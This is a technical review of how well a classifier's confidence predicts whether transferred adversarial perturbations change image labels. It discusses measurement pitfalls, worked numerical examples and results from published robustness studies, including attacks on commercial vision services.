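The results below are invented. They are for one attack at one budget, with the same 2,000 images given to two test models, A and B. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Test model's confidence | A: images | A: labels changed | A: changed by noise | B: images | B: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 200 | 65% (58–71) | 15% | 700 | 30% (27–33) |
| 50–80% | 300 | 50% (44–56) | 5% | 600 | 20% (17–23) |
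| 80–95% | 400 | 35% (30–40) | 2% | 400 | 12% (9–16) |
| 95–99% | 500 | 22% (19–26) | 0.4% | 200 | 7% (4–11) |
| Above 99% | 600 | 12% (10–15) | 0% | 100 | 4% (2–10) |

In A's column, the share of changed labels falls from 65% to 12% as confidence rises, and the intervals for neighbouring confidence bands don't overlap. Noise changes far fewer labels, so nearness to a boundary explains only part of the effect, even in the lowest band. The noise results also fall as confidence rises, as expected, because almost any perturbation can change a label when the margin is small. If the two columns had been alike, the test would have found nothing specific to transferred perturbations.

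B shows the same decline, but it is less confident than A and more resistant, losing 20% of its labels overall compared with A's 30%. Comparing only the models' average confidence and overall rates would therefore link higher confidence to greater vulnerability, even though within each model the more confident predictions are less vulnerable. Confidence also depends on the scale of a model's logits, so 95% may not mean the same thing for A and B. Each model needs its own table because pooling them mixes the relation between models with the relation within each. Here, pooling gives rates of 38% in the lowest confidence band and 11% in the highest, a shallower decline than in either model alone.

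Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the relation in one number. It replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it doesn't matter that confidence bunches up near 100%. For model A, the coefficient between confidence band and label change is −0.37, which seems modest next to a fivefold difference in rates. This is partly because a yes-or-no outcome limits how large the coefficient can be. If a share p of labels changes, the coefficient's magnitude is at most √(3p(1−p)), even when confidence separates the changed labels from the rest perfectly. That limit is 0.79 when 30% of labels change and 0.38 when 5% do, so coefficients from tests with different success rates can't be compared directly.

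A finer measure of resistance raises the limit on how well confidence can predict it. One such measure is the number of test models that change their label for each image. Yu and colleagues score attacks this way across 18 models, but these include the source model, which a count of transfer should leave out. Another is the norm at which the label first changes as one fixed perturbation is scaled up. This differs from recomputing the perturbation for each norm.

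Confidence intervals should reflect the number of source images, not the number of perturbed copies. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image services with 36,000 perturbed images per task and describes its conclusions as statistically adequate, but those images came from 200 originals under 180 attack settings. For a rate of 50%, the interval would be about half a percentage point either way if all 36,000 results were independent, and seven points if all copies of an image behaved alike. The correct width is somewhere between, and can be estimated by resampling whole source images, each with all its copies. This accounts only for the chance of drawing other images from the same pool, and results can vary noticeably from one sample of 1,000 to the next.

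### What recent reviews find wrong with common practice

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and found that several later ones do worse than older baselines under equal conditions. One older method averaged 52.7% across 13 models and defences, while two successors averaged 36.3% and 39.9%. The researchers blame unfair comparisons, including comparisons between attacks of different types. They recommend reporting how much computation an attack uses, because many recent attacks gain their strength by calculating far more gradients per image. They also recommend using the updated weights for the widely used ResNet models, which are more robust than the old ones. New weights can also change a model's confidence, so nobody can repeat a study that names only "ResNet-50" without specifying the weights.

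Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, criticise the use of large perturbation budgets and undefended models in tests. They list ten theories of why perturbations transfer. The main evidence for five of them came only from undefended models, and one of these is gradient similarity, on which much of the first-order account rests. Their protocol allows perturbations of up to 4/255, uses 5,000 ImageNet images and counts a success whenever the model's label changes. The success rate of one of the strongest attacks fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on a model with a defence from 2020.

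This doesn't refute the theories, and Djilani and colleagues say that many of them had the best tests available at the time. But a relation between confidence and survival measured at 16/255 on ordinary classifiers may not carry over to defended ones at 4/255. Strict conditions make this hard to check because they leave few label changes to analyse. With an ordinary source model, one attack on a heavily defended Swin-L transformer succeeded on 0.53% of images, about 27 in 5,000. An adversarially trained source model raised this to 8.16%, about 408 images, which is enough to divide into confidence bands.

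## Do confident images resist transfer? The measurements

Images that a classifier labels confidently resist transferred perturbations better than other images, but confidence only moderately predicts the outcome for any one image. Most of the evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Ozbulak and colleagues, who related transfer directly to the source image's softmax probabilities.

### The experiment on 19,025 photographs

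The seven models were five convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) and two vision transformers (ViT-B and the larger ViT-L). Each served as the source model with the other six as test models, for a total of 42 pairs. An image's transfer count is the number of pairs, from 0 to 42, in which the perturbation changed the test model's label.

Ozbulak and colleagues used three attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats plain gradient steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, so that each step partly follows the direction of earlier ones. Both ran for 50 steps within the L-infinity limit of 38/255. The third, Carlini and Wagner's attack, searches for a small perturbation, measured here by its L2 norm.

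With 19,025 images and 42 pairs, each attack had 799,050 chances to transfer. PGD succeeded 173,542 times (22%), the Carlini-Wagner attack 115,688 times (14%) and MI-FGSM 535,775 times (67%), producing 825,005 transferring examples in total. An attacker who can send only one finished image should expect lower rates, because the experimenters checked the other six models after every step, kept the smallest perturbation that changed a label, and retried failed attacks with another wrong class up to five times.

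### The correlations

For each image, Ozbulak and colleagues computed one minus the confidence, and also the ratio of the second-largest probability to the largest. Both numbers are high when the model is unsure. They then correlated each with the transfer count and with the smallest perturbation norm that transferred:

| | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus confidence and transfer count | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
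| Probability ratio and transfer count | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| One minus confidence and smallest L2 norm | −0.60 | −0.54 | −0.58 |
| Probability ratio and smallest L2 norm | −0.64 | −0.59 | −0.54 |

All the coefficients have the expected sign, with less confident images transferring in more pairs and needing smaller perturbations. With this many images, chance could move a coefficient by only about 0.01. The true relation between confidence and the smallest norm may be somewhat stronger than the table shows, because the most resistant images, whose prediction no perturbation changed, have no smallest norm and have to be left out.

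Confidence predicts the transfer count least well for MI-FGSM, the attack that transferred most often. This fits the first-order account, because a very strong attack overcomes nearly all margins. MI-FGSM's perturbations were also much larger. Among those that transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the average L2 norm was 22.2 for MI-FGSM and 7.0 for PGD.

The first-order account also suggests that the probability ratio should predict better than confidence, because the ratio determines the logit margin and confidence doesn't. The ratio did better for perturbation norm under two attacks, but no better for the transfer count. This may be partly because ratios of 0.001 and 0.00001 are nearly equal but correspond to margins of 6.9 and 11.5, so the difference between them would have little effect on an ordinary linear correlation. The paper doesn't say which correlation coefficient it uses,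 and it doesn't test the logit margin itself.

Confidence is a good predictor of transfer for a measure that takes only a single pass through a model. Under PGD, it correlated with the transfer count as strongly as the smallest L2 norm that transferred to any model (−0.61 for the norm), and finding that norm requires running the attack on every pair.

### What 0.61 means for one image

Squaring 0.61 gives 0.37, so a straight-line prediction from confidence accounts for 37% of the variance in transfer count under PGD. The typical error of such a prediction is still 79% as large as it would be if one ignored confidence and guessed the average for every image. Put another way, if both quantities followed a bell curve, the less confident of two randomly chosen images would have the higher transfer count about 71% of the time. For MI-FGSM the figure would be 64%. (Confidence bunches up near 100%,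 so these percentages are rough.)

Even this overstates what confidence can tell someone who cares about one test model. A count over 42 pairs averages out much of the luck of individual pairs, and a single label change doesn't. The supplement from Ozbulak and colleagues makes it possible to see the difference, because it gives transfer rates for groups of images sorted by probability ratio. For PGD perturbations from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the rates work out as follows:

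| Images, sorted by probability ratio | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| Lowest 10% (largest margins) | 7% |
| Next 15% | 11% |
| Middle 50% | 26% |
| Next 15% | 47% |
| Highest 10% (smallest margins) | 69% |

The rates rise steadily, and the last is more than nine times the first. But the rank correlation between these groups and a label change is only about 0.37, while the highest possible value is 0.79 when 29% of labels change. Nearly a third of the images with the smallest margins kept their labels, and the labels of one in fourteen with the largest margins changed. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a stronger conclusion by Katzir and Elovici, that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific example will transfer to an unseen model.

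Not every label change is a serious error. Ozbulak and colleagues found that many perturbed images moved to a closely related class, such as from "red wine" to "goblet" or from "albatross" to "black stork". ImageNet has many such pairs, and a model that splits its probability between the two classes will have low confidence. Some of the measured relation between confidence and resistance therefore comes from labels that a person might also mix up.

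### Whose confidence was it?

The paper and its supplement define the softmax output as that of "a model described by its parameters", but don't specify which of the seven models. Each image had one value, which the experimenters correlated with a count over all 42 pairs, so it can't always have been the test model's own output. If it came from a single model, that model was the test model in six pairs, the source model in six others, and neither in the remaining 30. The 0.61 would then mostly measure how well one model's confidence predicts label changes on others.

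The ratio could also be an average over the seven models, and the supplement gives some reason to think that it didn't come from one model throughout. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the tenth of images with the highest ratios accounted for about half of all the changed labels on AlexNet, 32% on ResNet-50 and 30% on ViT-L. One model's ratio would be unlikely to identify the weak images so well on three such different networks. An average might, and so might the test model's own ratio, if the experimenters used that for the tables. This is a guess, but the source of the ratio matters to anyone who wants to reuse the 0.61 figure, because the relation could be stronger with the test model's own confidence and weaker with a single source model's.

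### Easily changed images and resistant ones

Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that the probability ratio is better at identifying easily changed images than resistant ones. When they removed equal numbers of images from both ends of the ranking, average transfer fell slightly. With the top and bottom tenths removed, for example, transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 under PGD fell from 29.4% to 27.1%. The easily changed images must therefore have been further above average transfer than the resistant ones were below it.

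The supplement reports this for seven pairs, using for each test model the source model whose PGD perturbations transferred to it most often. "Large" and "small" below mean the tenth of images with the largest and smallest margins:

| Source and test model | PGD: large | PGD: all | PGD: small | MI-FGSM: large | MI-FGSM: all | MI-FGSM: small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L to AlexNet | 1.7% | 34.2% | 88.2% | 80.6% | 94.2% | 98.9% |
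| AlexNet to SqueezeNet | 5.6% | 47.8% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-16 | 5.4% | 33.6% | 75.4% | 80.0% | 90.5% | 95.6% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 7.4% | 29.4% | 69.2% | 53.2% | 68.2% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 5.4% | 27.7% | 73.2% | 51.7% | 68.6% | 83.5% |
| ViT-L to ViT-B | 52.6% | 67.2% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B to ViT-L | 27.5% | 44.7% | 72.8% | 50.3% | 63.6% | 75.7% |

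For the convolutional test models, much of the asymmetry arises because rates can't go below 0% or above 100%. When the average rate is 29.4%, a group can be 70 points above it but only 29 points below. Odds don't have this limit. On ResNet-50 under PGD, the odds of a label change were 5.4 times higher than average in the small-margin tenth and 5.2 times lower in the large-margin tenth, which is nearly symmetric. The asymmetry also disappears or reverses under MI-FGSM, which changed most labels and so left more room below the average than above it. On AlexNet, the large-margin tenth was 13.6 points below the average and the small-margin tenth only 4.7 points above.

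The pattern was different for the two transformers. PGD perturbations from ViT-L changed 67.2% of ViT-B's labels. The rate was 19 points higher than this for the tenth of images with the smallest margins and 15 points lower for the tenth with the largest, even though an average of 67.2% leaves more room below than above. Over half of the images with the largest margins still changed labels. The two networks share a design and differ mainly in size, so their gradients may align well enough for a transferred perturbation to work almost like a direct one, in which case a large margin protects an image much less.

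Whether resistant images are "harder to identify" also depends on the goal. A prediction that the large-margin tenth of images would keep their labels on ResNet-50 under PGD would be right 93% of the time, and a prediction that the small-margin tenth would lose theirs would be right 69% of the time. The first prediction is more accurate but improves less on the base rate, because 71% of all the images kept their labels and 29% lost them.

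### Images that random noise can change

Ozbulak and colleagues also sorted the images without using probabilities. The first group held the 9,615 images for which noise or contrast changes had altered at least one model's predicted label, and the second held the remaining 9,410. PGD perturbations from ViT-L changed AlexNet's label for 55.2% of the first group and 12.7% of the second. They changed ViT-B's label for 80.8% of the first group and 53.3% of the second.

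The first group is mostly images that are fragile on the weaker networks. Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's label for 7,027 images but ViT-L's for only 544. Yet the same grouping also separates images when a perturbation is transferred between two transformers, which noise hardly affected. Closeness to a decision boundary therefore seems to be partly a property of the image, shared by models of quite different design. Otherwise, one model's confidence would be of little use in predicting what happens on another.

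The extremes of the transfer count suggest the same thing. Averaged over the three attacks, 585 images transferred in fewer than 5 of the 42 pairs, while 1,743 transferred in more than 25.

### How much the choice of images matters

Many studies test 1,000 images, so Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from their 19,025, recorded the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The lowest and highest rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. When they drew only from images with mid-range probability ratios, the difference fell to 7.6 points. They warn that studies can reach conflicting results because of the images they happen to use.

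The 12.5-point difference is less alarming than it sounds because it separates the most extreme of 10,000 draws. For PGD perturbations transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, the lowest draw gave 38.7% and the highest 51.2%. (From AlexNet to SqueezeNet, the difference was slightly larger, at 13.6 points.) At a transfer rate of about 45%, chance alone should produce a gap of roughly 12 points between the extremes, however much the images differ in fragility. A single study with 1,000 random images has a margin of error of about three points either way, and two such studies will usually agree to within about four.

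The fall to 7.6 is harder to explain. For a yes-or-no outcome, the spread between random samples depends almost entirely on the overall rate and the sample size. Filtering left 9,511 images with a rate of 42.0%, and 10,000 random samples from those should still have spread over about 11 points. Neither the paper nor the supplement explains the difference, so it would be unwise to rely on a confidence filter to make success rates more stable. A filter can, however, make the average perturbation norm more stable, because the norm varies from image to image and the filter can remove the extremes. The spread in average L2 norm fell from 1.01 to 0.71.

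Choosing images non-randomly can distort results far more. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, attacked models that had learned a different set of classes from the source models, and compared results by the class of the source image. With "snake" as the target label, they succeeded on 84% of monkey pictures but only 32% of clothing pictures. With "beetle" as the target, success ranged from 16% for fungus to 51% for terriers. They didn't measure confidence, and their attacks were targeted. Still, if a model's most confident predictions come mainly from a few classes, a tester could easily mistake the effect of class for the effect of confidence. Pestana, Liu and colleagues, in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*, warn that even the relative performance of two algorithms can change with the dataset.

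### Hard images on commercial services

All seven of those models were public research networks trained on ImageNet. *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, published in 2022, attacked four commercial services: Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. The experimenters didn't know the services' design or training data. They trained their own source models, mostly ResNets of three depths, on about 5,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They then ran nine attacks on 20 photographs from each class, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, or about 25/255. A second task, classifying faces by gender, used 200 more images and left out Google, which doesn't offer gender classification.

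Each service returns several labels from its own vocabulary, so the experimenters listed by hand the labels they would accept for each of the ten classes. They counted an error if none of these appeared with a high enough score. The minimum was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which generally give lower scores. Averaged over the attacks from ResNet source models, the error rate for objects was 23% on Google, 19% on Baidu, 7% on AWS and 6% on Aliyun. The experimenters caution against using these figures to rank the services.

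They measured the effects of perturbation norm and wrong-label confidence, and also compared source images that the source model had misclassified before any perturbation with all the others. In every comparison, perturbed versions of the misclassified images caused errors on the services at least as often as perturbed versions of the others, and usually more often. They suggest that the misclassified images lie closer to the decision boundary, and recommend keeping a pool of such images for testing a model's robustness.

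A small model trained on a few thousand photographs picked out images that were also more vulnerable on large commercial systems, which the ImageNet experiment couldn't have shown. But this isn't a direct test of confidence, because a model can misclassify an image with high confidence. The experimenters also measured hardness on the source model, not on the service. They don't describe removing images that the service had already failed to recognize, so some of the extra errors may have occurred without any perturbation.

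The services return a score with each label, so the same experiment could have included a direct test of whether confident images resist transfer, analyzed separately for each service.

### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report transfer by source-image confidence, either for newer classifiers or for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) counts only images that the test model classifies correctly before perturbation, but reports the results by training method. *Defense That Attacks* compares source models, and suggests that perturbations from adversarially trained models transfer better because they disrupt features that many networks rely on. Attacks of that kind might well weaken the link between confidence and resistance to transfer, as MI-FGSM did.

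*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports that, on medical images, transferred perturbations succeeded 72% to 82.4% of the time between convolutional networks and 91.1% to 93.4% of the time between vision transformers. This leaves few images that resisted the attack to study.

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) is the closest work on vision-language models, but its perturbations attack the confidence score itself, so that it separates correct answers from incorrect ones less well. This separation is measured by AUROC, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher score than an incorrect one. Perturbations lowered AUROC by 0.444 to 0.760 on the model they were computed on, but by at most 0.051 on any other model. So an attacker without access to the test model could do little to spoil its confidence scores, at least by this method. It is still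 unknown whether a high score on the unperturbed picture makes the answer harder to change.

The missing test could use an existing method. *SCOOTER* (2025) already counts how many models each perturbed image affects and correlates the count with how noticeable people find the change. Replacing the human ratings with each test model's confidence in the source image would give a modern counterpart to the 2021 correlations. Confidence is also easier to obtain than the per-image measures that *OTI* (2026) reviews, which rely on groups of source models, trained predictors or gradients.

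## What a larger perturbation changes, and what happens to the images that survive

Raising the perturbation norm changes more labels on every test model, and the images that keep their labels become less typical. The survivors at two norms are therefore different groups of images, so comparing them makes it easy to misjudge how the perturbation affected the model's confidence.

### Five images and three test models

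Suppose an experimenter computes one perturbation for each of five images on a source model, scales it up without changing its direction, and tests the perturbed images on three models. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each unit of norm reduces every image's margin by 0.2 on model 1, 0.1 on model 2 and 0.4 on model 3. These are the values of g·c in the first-order formula. Dividing an image's margin on a model by that model's value gives the norm at which the image reaches the decision boundary.

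| Image | Model 1: margin | Model 1: norm at boundary | Model 2: margin | Model 2: norm at boundary | Model 3: margin | Model 3: norm at boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1.2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 6 | 15 |
| E | 9 | 45 | 8 | 80 | 10 | 25 |

At three norms, the models misclassify these images:

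| Norm | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | none | A, C | none |
| 12 | A, B, C | A, B | A, B, C | A, B |
| 24 | A, B, C, D | A, B, D | A, B, C, D | A, B, D |

Each model's errors at one norm include all its errors at the smaller norms. The models also share more of their errors as the norm grows. The number of images that cause an error on at least one model rises from two at norm 4 to three at norm 12 and four at norm 24, while the number that cause an error on all three models rises from zero to two and then three.

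Some of this overlap is automatic, because models that misclassify most images must share many errors. At norm 24 the error rates are 80%, 60% and 80%. If the errors were independent, all three models would misclassify 1.9 of the 5 images on average (5 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8), but they actually share 3 errors. At norm 12 they would share 0.7 on average, but they actually share 2. Only the overlap beyond what independent errors would produce is evidence of shared weaknesses.

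The labels change in the order A, B, C, D, E on model 1, B, A, D, C, E on model 2, and A, C, B, D, E on model 3. On each model they change in order of increasing margin, so the orders differ only because the margins rank the images differently on each model. Image C, for example, has the second-largest margin on model 2 and the second-smallest on model 3. With real models, slopes and cosines also vary from image to image, which changes the order further.

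Margins from different models aren't comparable. Image B reaches the boundary at norm 5 on all three models, although its margin is 0.5 on model 2 and 2 on model 3. Image D's margin is three times as large on model 3 as on model 2, yet a smaller perturbation changes its predicted label on model 3.

Real models share far more errors than chance would produce. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) attacked 17 classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist perturbations, using the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Under attack, each model labelled between 47% and 64% of the images correctly. All 17 models misclassified 2,471 of the images, none misclassified 3,319, and the models were divided on the remaining 4,210. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of images that all 17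 misclassified would have been less than one, as would the expected number that none misclassified. Some of the 2,471 images were probably hard to classify even without a perturbation. But the researchers attacked each model directly, so the overlap can't come from giving every model the same perturbed image. Many images seem to be fragile, or resistant, on a wide range of models.

### Why the survivors can look more confident

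The same example gives a strange result for model 1's survivors. The table converts margins to confidence as if there were only two classes.

| Norm | Survivors | Margins left | Average margin left | Average confidence | Survivors' average margin before the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D, E | 0.4, 1, 2, 4, 9 | 3.28 | 84% | 3.28 |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | 0.2, 1.2, 3.2, 8.2 | 3.2 | 82% | 4.0 |
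| 12 | D, E | 1.6, 6.6 | 4.1 | 92% | 6.5 |
| 24 | E | 4.2 | 4.2 | 99% | 9.0 |

Every image loses margin at every step, and E's falls from 9 to 4.2. Yet the survivors' average margin goes from 3.28 to 3.2, then 4.1, then 4.2, because the images with small margins drop out of the average. The average confidence on correctly labelled images would rise from 84% to 99%, and a reader who saw this on a chart could easily and wrongly conclude that larger perturbations make the model more certain.

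Whether the average rises depends on how the margins are spread. Suppose the perturbation has removed t from every margin. The survivors are the images whose original margin m was larger than t, and their average margin is now the average of m − t. If the original margins are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, this average falls steadily as t grows. If they follow an exponential distribution, it doesn't change, because losing the weakest images raises the average by exactly as much as the perturbation lowers it. If a few images have far larger margins than the rest, as E does, the average can rise. The line on the chart can therefore stay flat while the perturbation steadily reduces every margin.

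Keeping the group of images fixed removes the problem. Images D and E survive up to norm 12, and their average margin falls from 6.5 to 5.7 at norm 4, then to 4.1 at norm 12. Another option is to average over all five images and count the margin as negative once the label has changed, which gives 3.28, 2.48, 0.88 and −1.52.

The last column of the table also rises, but this rise is evidence of the relation between confidence and resistance, because it shows that the images that survive larger perturbations had larger margins to begin with. A report that gives the "confidence of surviving images" needs to specify whether that is the model's confidence before or after the perturbation.

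### Confidence after the perturbation, measured

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) measured confidence under attack for all 6,466 distinct designs in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers. They attacked each network directly with the fast gradient sign method, at L-infinity norms from 0.1/255 to 8/255 and also at 255/255. For each network and norm, they recorded the average confidence separately for the images it labelled correctly and those it didn't.

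On CIFAR-10, the average confidence of images still classified correctly fell as the perturbation norm grew. Losing low-confidence images from this group should have raised the average, so the typical surviving image's confidence probably fell more than the average did.

Confidence in wrong labels rose up to a certain norm and then fell. The rise fits the first-order account, because an image that has crossed the boundary moves further into the wrong class as the perturbation grows. In the worked example, the wrong class's average lead on model 1 grows from 0.4 at norm 4 to 1.3 at norm 12 and 3.0 at norm 24, even though images C and D join the group late and with small leads. The fall doesn't fit the first-order account. A plausible reason for it is that the fast gradient sign method computes its direction once, at the source image, and far enough away this direction no longer leads deeper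 into the wrong class.

Another measurement by Jung and colleagues suggests that conditions at the source image matter less as the norm grows. They estimated each network's steepness from its Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each pixel value. Flatter networks better resisted both the fast gradient sign method and small perturbations from stronger attacks. At larger norms, steepness predicted resistance to the stronger attacks much less well.

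All these attacks were direct. A transferred perturbation reduces the margin more slowly, so the same changes in confidence should appear at larger norms.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* reports a related measurement for transferred perturbations on a gender classifier based on VGG-16. Perturbed images on which the test model's loss had a larger gradient transferred more often, whatever method had produced them. If the experimenters measured the gradient at the perturbed image, as their description suggests, part of this relation follows from how the loss gradient is calculated. With two classes, the gradient contains the factor one minus the probability of the correct label, which is above one half for every misclassified image and below one half for every survivor. The loss gradient would therefore be larger for a misclassified image than for a survivor even if the difference between the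 model's two logits were equally steep at both.

### How errors grow with the norm

Most published curves of error against norm come from networks of the 2010s. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3 directly on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using L-infinity norms from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The fast gradient sign method halved the network's accuracy at the smallest norms. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to a norm of 32, before slowly falling to almost zero at 128. A method that took many small steps towards the least likely class was much more effective, and at fairly small norms it made the network misclassify most of the images it had originally classified correctly.

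Transfer keeps increasing with perturbation size after the success of a direct attack has levelled off. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) computed perturbations on one Inception v3 network and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. Doubling the norm from 8 to 16 steps increased the number of images that succeeded on the source model by less than 1%, while the number that also succeeded on the test model grew by more than 20%. At 8 steps, the direct attack had already changed nearly all the labels it would change, but many transferred perturbations were still too small to overcome the test model's margins. Confidence therefore separates the images that survive from the rest at higher norms for transfer than for direct attack.

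Such a curve includes errors the model makes without any attack. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unperturbed validation images. At 16 steps, perturbations towards the least likely class had a conditional transfer rate of 13% from one Inception v3 network to the other, but the test model's error rate over all perturbed images was 32%.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested all 306 ordered pairs of 18 ImageNet networks. In attacks that used repeated gradient steps, untargeted transfer rose as the L-infinity limit increased from 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. These perturbations are very large, since 0.3 is about 76 of 255 intensity levels. At 0.3, transfer was close to 100% between networks of the same family but different depths, such as two ResNets, and was often much lower between families. Transfer could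 also depend on direction. Perturbations from VGG-16 transferred very well to Inception-v2, while those from Inception-v2 did much worse on VGG networks. Perturbations with the same norm limit can therefore leave almost no surviving images on one test model and many on another, even when they come from the same source model.

A few images are misclassified only when the perturbation is very large. Liu and colleagues enlarged the perturbation along VGG-16's gradient until both VGG-16 and ResNet-152 misclassified each image. Doing this for every image required a typical change of up to 81 steps per pixel value, or up to 87 when they used only the gradient's signs. Attack methods have improved a great deal since then. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest attack changed nearly all of VGG-16's labels at a limit of 16 steps.

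### When an image gets its label back

In the worked example, an image misclassified at one perturbation norm stays misclassified at every larger norm. In practice, a larger perturbation sometimes restores the correct label.

One reason a larger perturbation can fail on an image that a smaller one fooled is that most attacks compute a new perturbation for each norm. Image B has a margin of 1 on model 1, so a perturbation of norm 6 that reduces the margin by 0.2 per unit of norm changes its label. If the experimenter runs the attack again with a limit of 12, it may find a direction that works better on the source model but reduces the margin on model 1 by only 0.08 per unit. The margin then falls by 0.96, and B keeps its label.

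As its norm grows, a perturbation with a fixed direction can also cross the decision boundary twice, because the margin doesn't fall in a straight line. If an image's margin at norm e is 1 − 0.4e + 0.03e², the model gives the wrong label between norms of about 3.3 and 10, and the correct label outside that range. Liu and colleagues found that the norms that worked for a single image could form several separate intervals. They therefore searched for the smallest such norm in steps of 0.1 rather than by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range and can miss the first crossing.

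The effect can be large enough to show up in a network's overall accuracy. In their study of adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 network with a single step away from the source image and towards the least likely class:

| L-infinity norm, in steps of 255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% |
| 2 | 30.8% |
| 4 | 27.2% |
| 8 | 27.2% |
| 16 | 29.5% |

The direction of the step was the same at every norm. Accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points between 8 and 16 steps, so at least about 1,150 of the 50,000 images were misclassified at 8 steps and classified correctly at 16. The number may be much higher, because other images presumably changed from correct to incorrect.

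Training can even make a network more accurate on perturbed images than on unperturbed ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on images perturbed by the fast gradient sign method, and it labelled 88.7% of such images correctly with a perturbation of 8 steps, compared with 76.6% of unperturbed images. The method uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation contains information about the label, which the network had learned to use. They call this label leaking. It disappeared when they used perturbation methods that don't need the correct label.

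The experimenter can avoid both problems by scaling up a single perturbation and recording the norm at which the label first changes. An image then counts as a survivor only if it kept its label at every norm up to the current one, so the survivors at a larger norm are always a subset of those at a smaller one. If the experimenter instead recomputes the perturbation at each norm, the results table should also include the number of images that regained their labels. A large number would mean survival at a single norm is a poor measure of an image's resistance.

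### Does the L2 norm matter more than the L-infinity norm?

The best-known comparison of the two norms also comes from the attacks on four commercial services in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. The L2 norm's correlation with the services' error rates was above 0.8, while the L-infinity norm's was at most 0.41. Because the two norms were correlated with each other at 0.51, the researchers subtracted the part of the L-infinity norm that the L2 norm could predict. The remainder had almost no correlation with the error rate, with values between −0.04 and −0.07 on the four services.

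The first-order account gives a reason to expect this, because the drop in margin depends on the perturbation's L2 norm, not on the largest change to any single pixel. A perturbation that changes only a few pixels, even by a lot, should therefore reduce the margin only slightly.

However, the comparison favored the L2 norm. Most of the attacks reached the same L-infinity limit of 0.1, so this norm varied too little to predict much about which would do better. The L2 norm varied more because a single-step attack moves nearly every pixel value by the full limit, while an attack with many steps moves some of them back. Single-step methods also have an advantage in transfer, which may explain some of the correlation. Because each error rate describes a whole batch of images, the 0.8 correlation shows which kinds of attack transfer well. It can't be compared with the correlation of 0.61 between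 low confidence and transfer count, which was measured across individual images.

The experimenters then tried to test the L2 norm directly. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, which gives the largest possible L2 norm for that L-infinity limit. They drew new random signs until the result fooled the source model or they had made 1,000 attempts. These perturbations did well on all four services. The table compares them with the fast gradient sign method, whose figures are estimated from the experimenters' regression, and with the average of all nine attacks.

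| Service | Random signs | Fast gradient sign method | Average attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 39.1% | about 30% | 23% |
| Baidu | 36.7% | about 27% | 19% |
| Aliyun | 25.4% | about 14% | 6% |
| AWS | 16.5% | about 14% | 7% |

They concluded that raising the L2 norm while holding the L-infinity norm fixed increases transfer. But the fast gradient sign method also moves almost every pixel value by 0.1, so its L2 norm is practically the same as that of the random signs. The L2 norm alone therefore doesn't explain why random signs work better than a perturbation of equal size that follows the source model's gradient.

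### Did the noise select fragile images?

The rule for accepting random signs may explain the difference. To first order, random signs of size 0.1 change the source model's margin by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 times the slope g. The best of 1,000 attempts is typically about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, so it lowers the margin by about 0.32g. An image passes only if its margin is smaller than that, so its estimated input distance on the source model must be below about 0.32. The images that pass are therefore extremely close to the source model's decision boundary compared with the size of the perturbation, which has an L2 norm of about 89 for a 512 by 512 pixel image.

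Heavy noise can also change a label by obscuring the picture, an effect the first-order formula does not account for. Images that pass for this reason may not be close to the boundary, but they are sensitive to noise, and other models may well be sensitive to noise on the same images. Images that the source model already misclassified would usually pass on the first attempt, and these were also among the more vulnerable images on the services. In the experiment on 19,025 photographs, the images whose labels noise could change were also more vulnerable to gradient perturbations.

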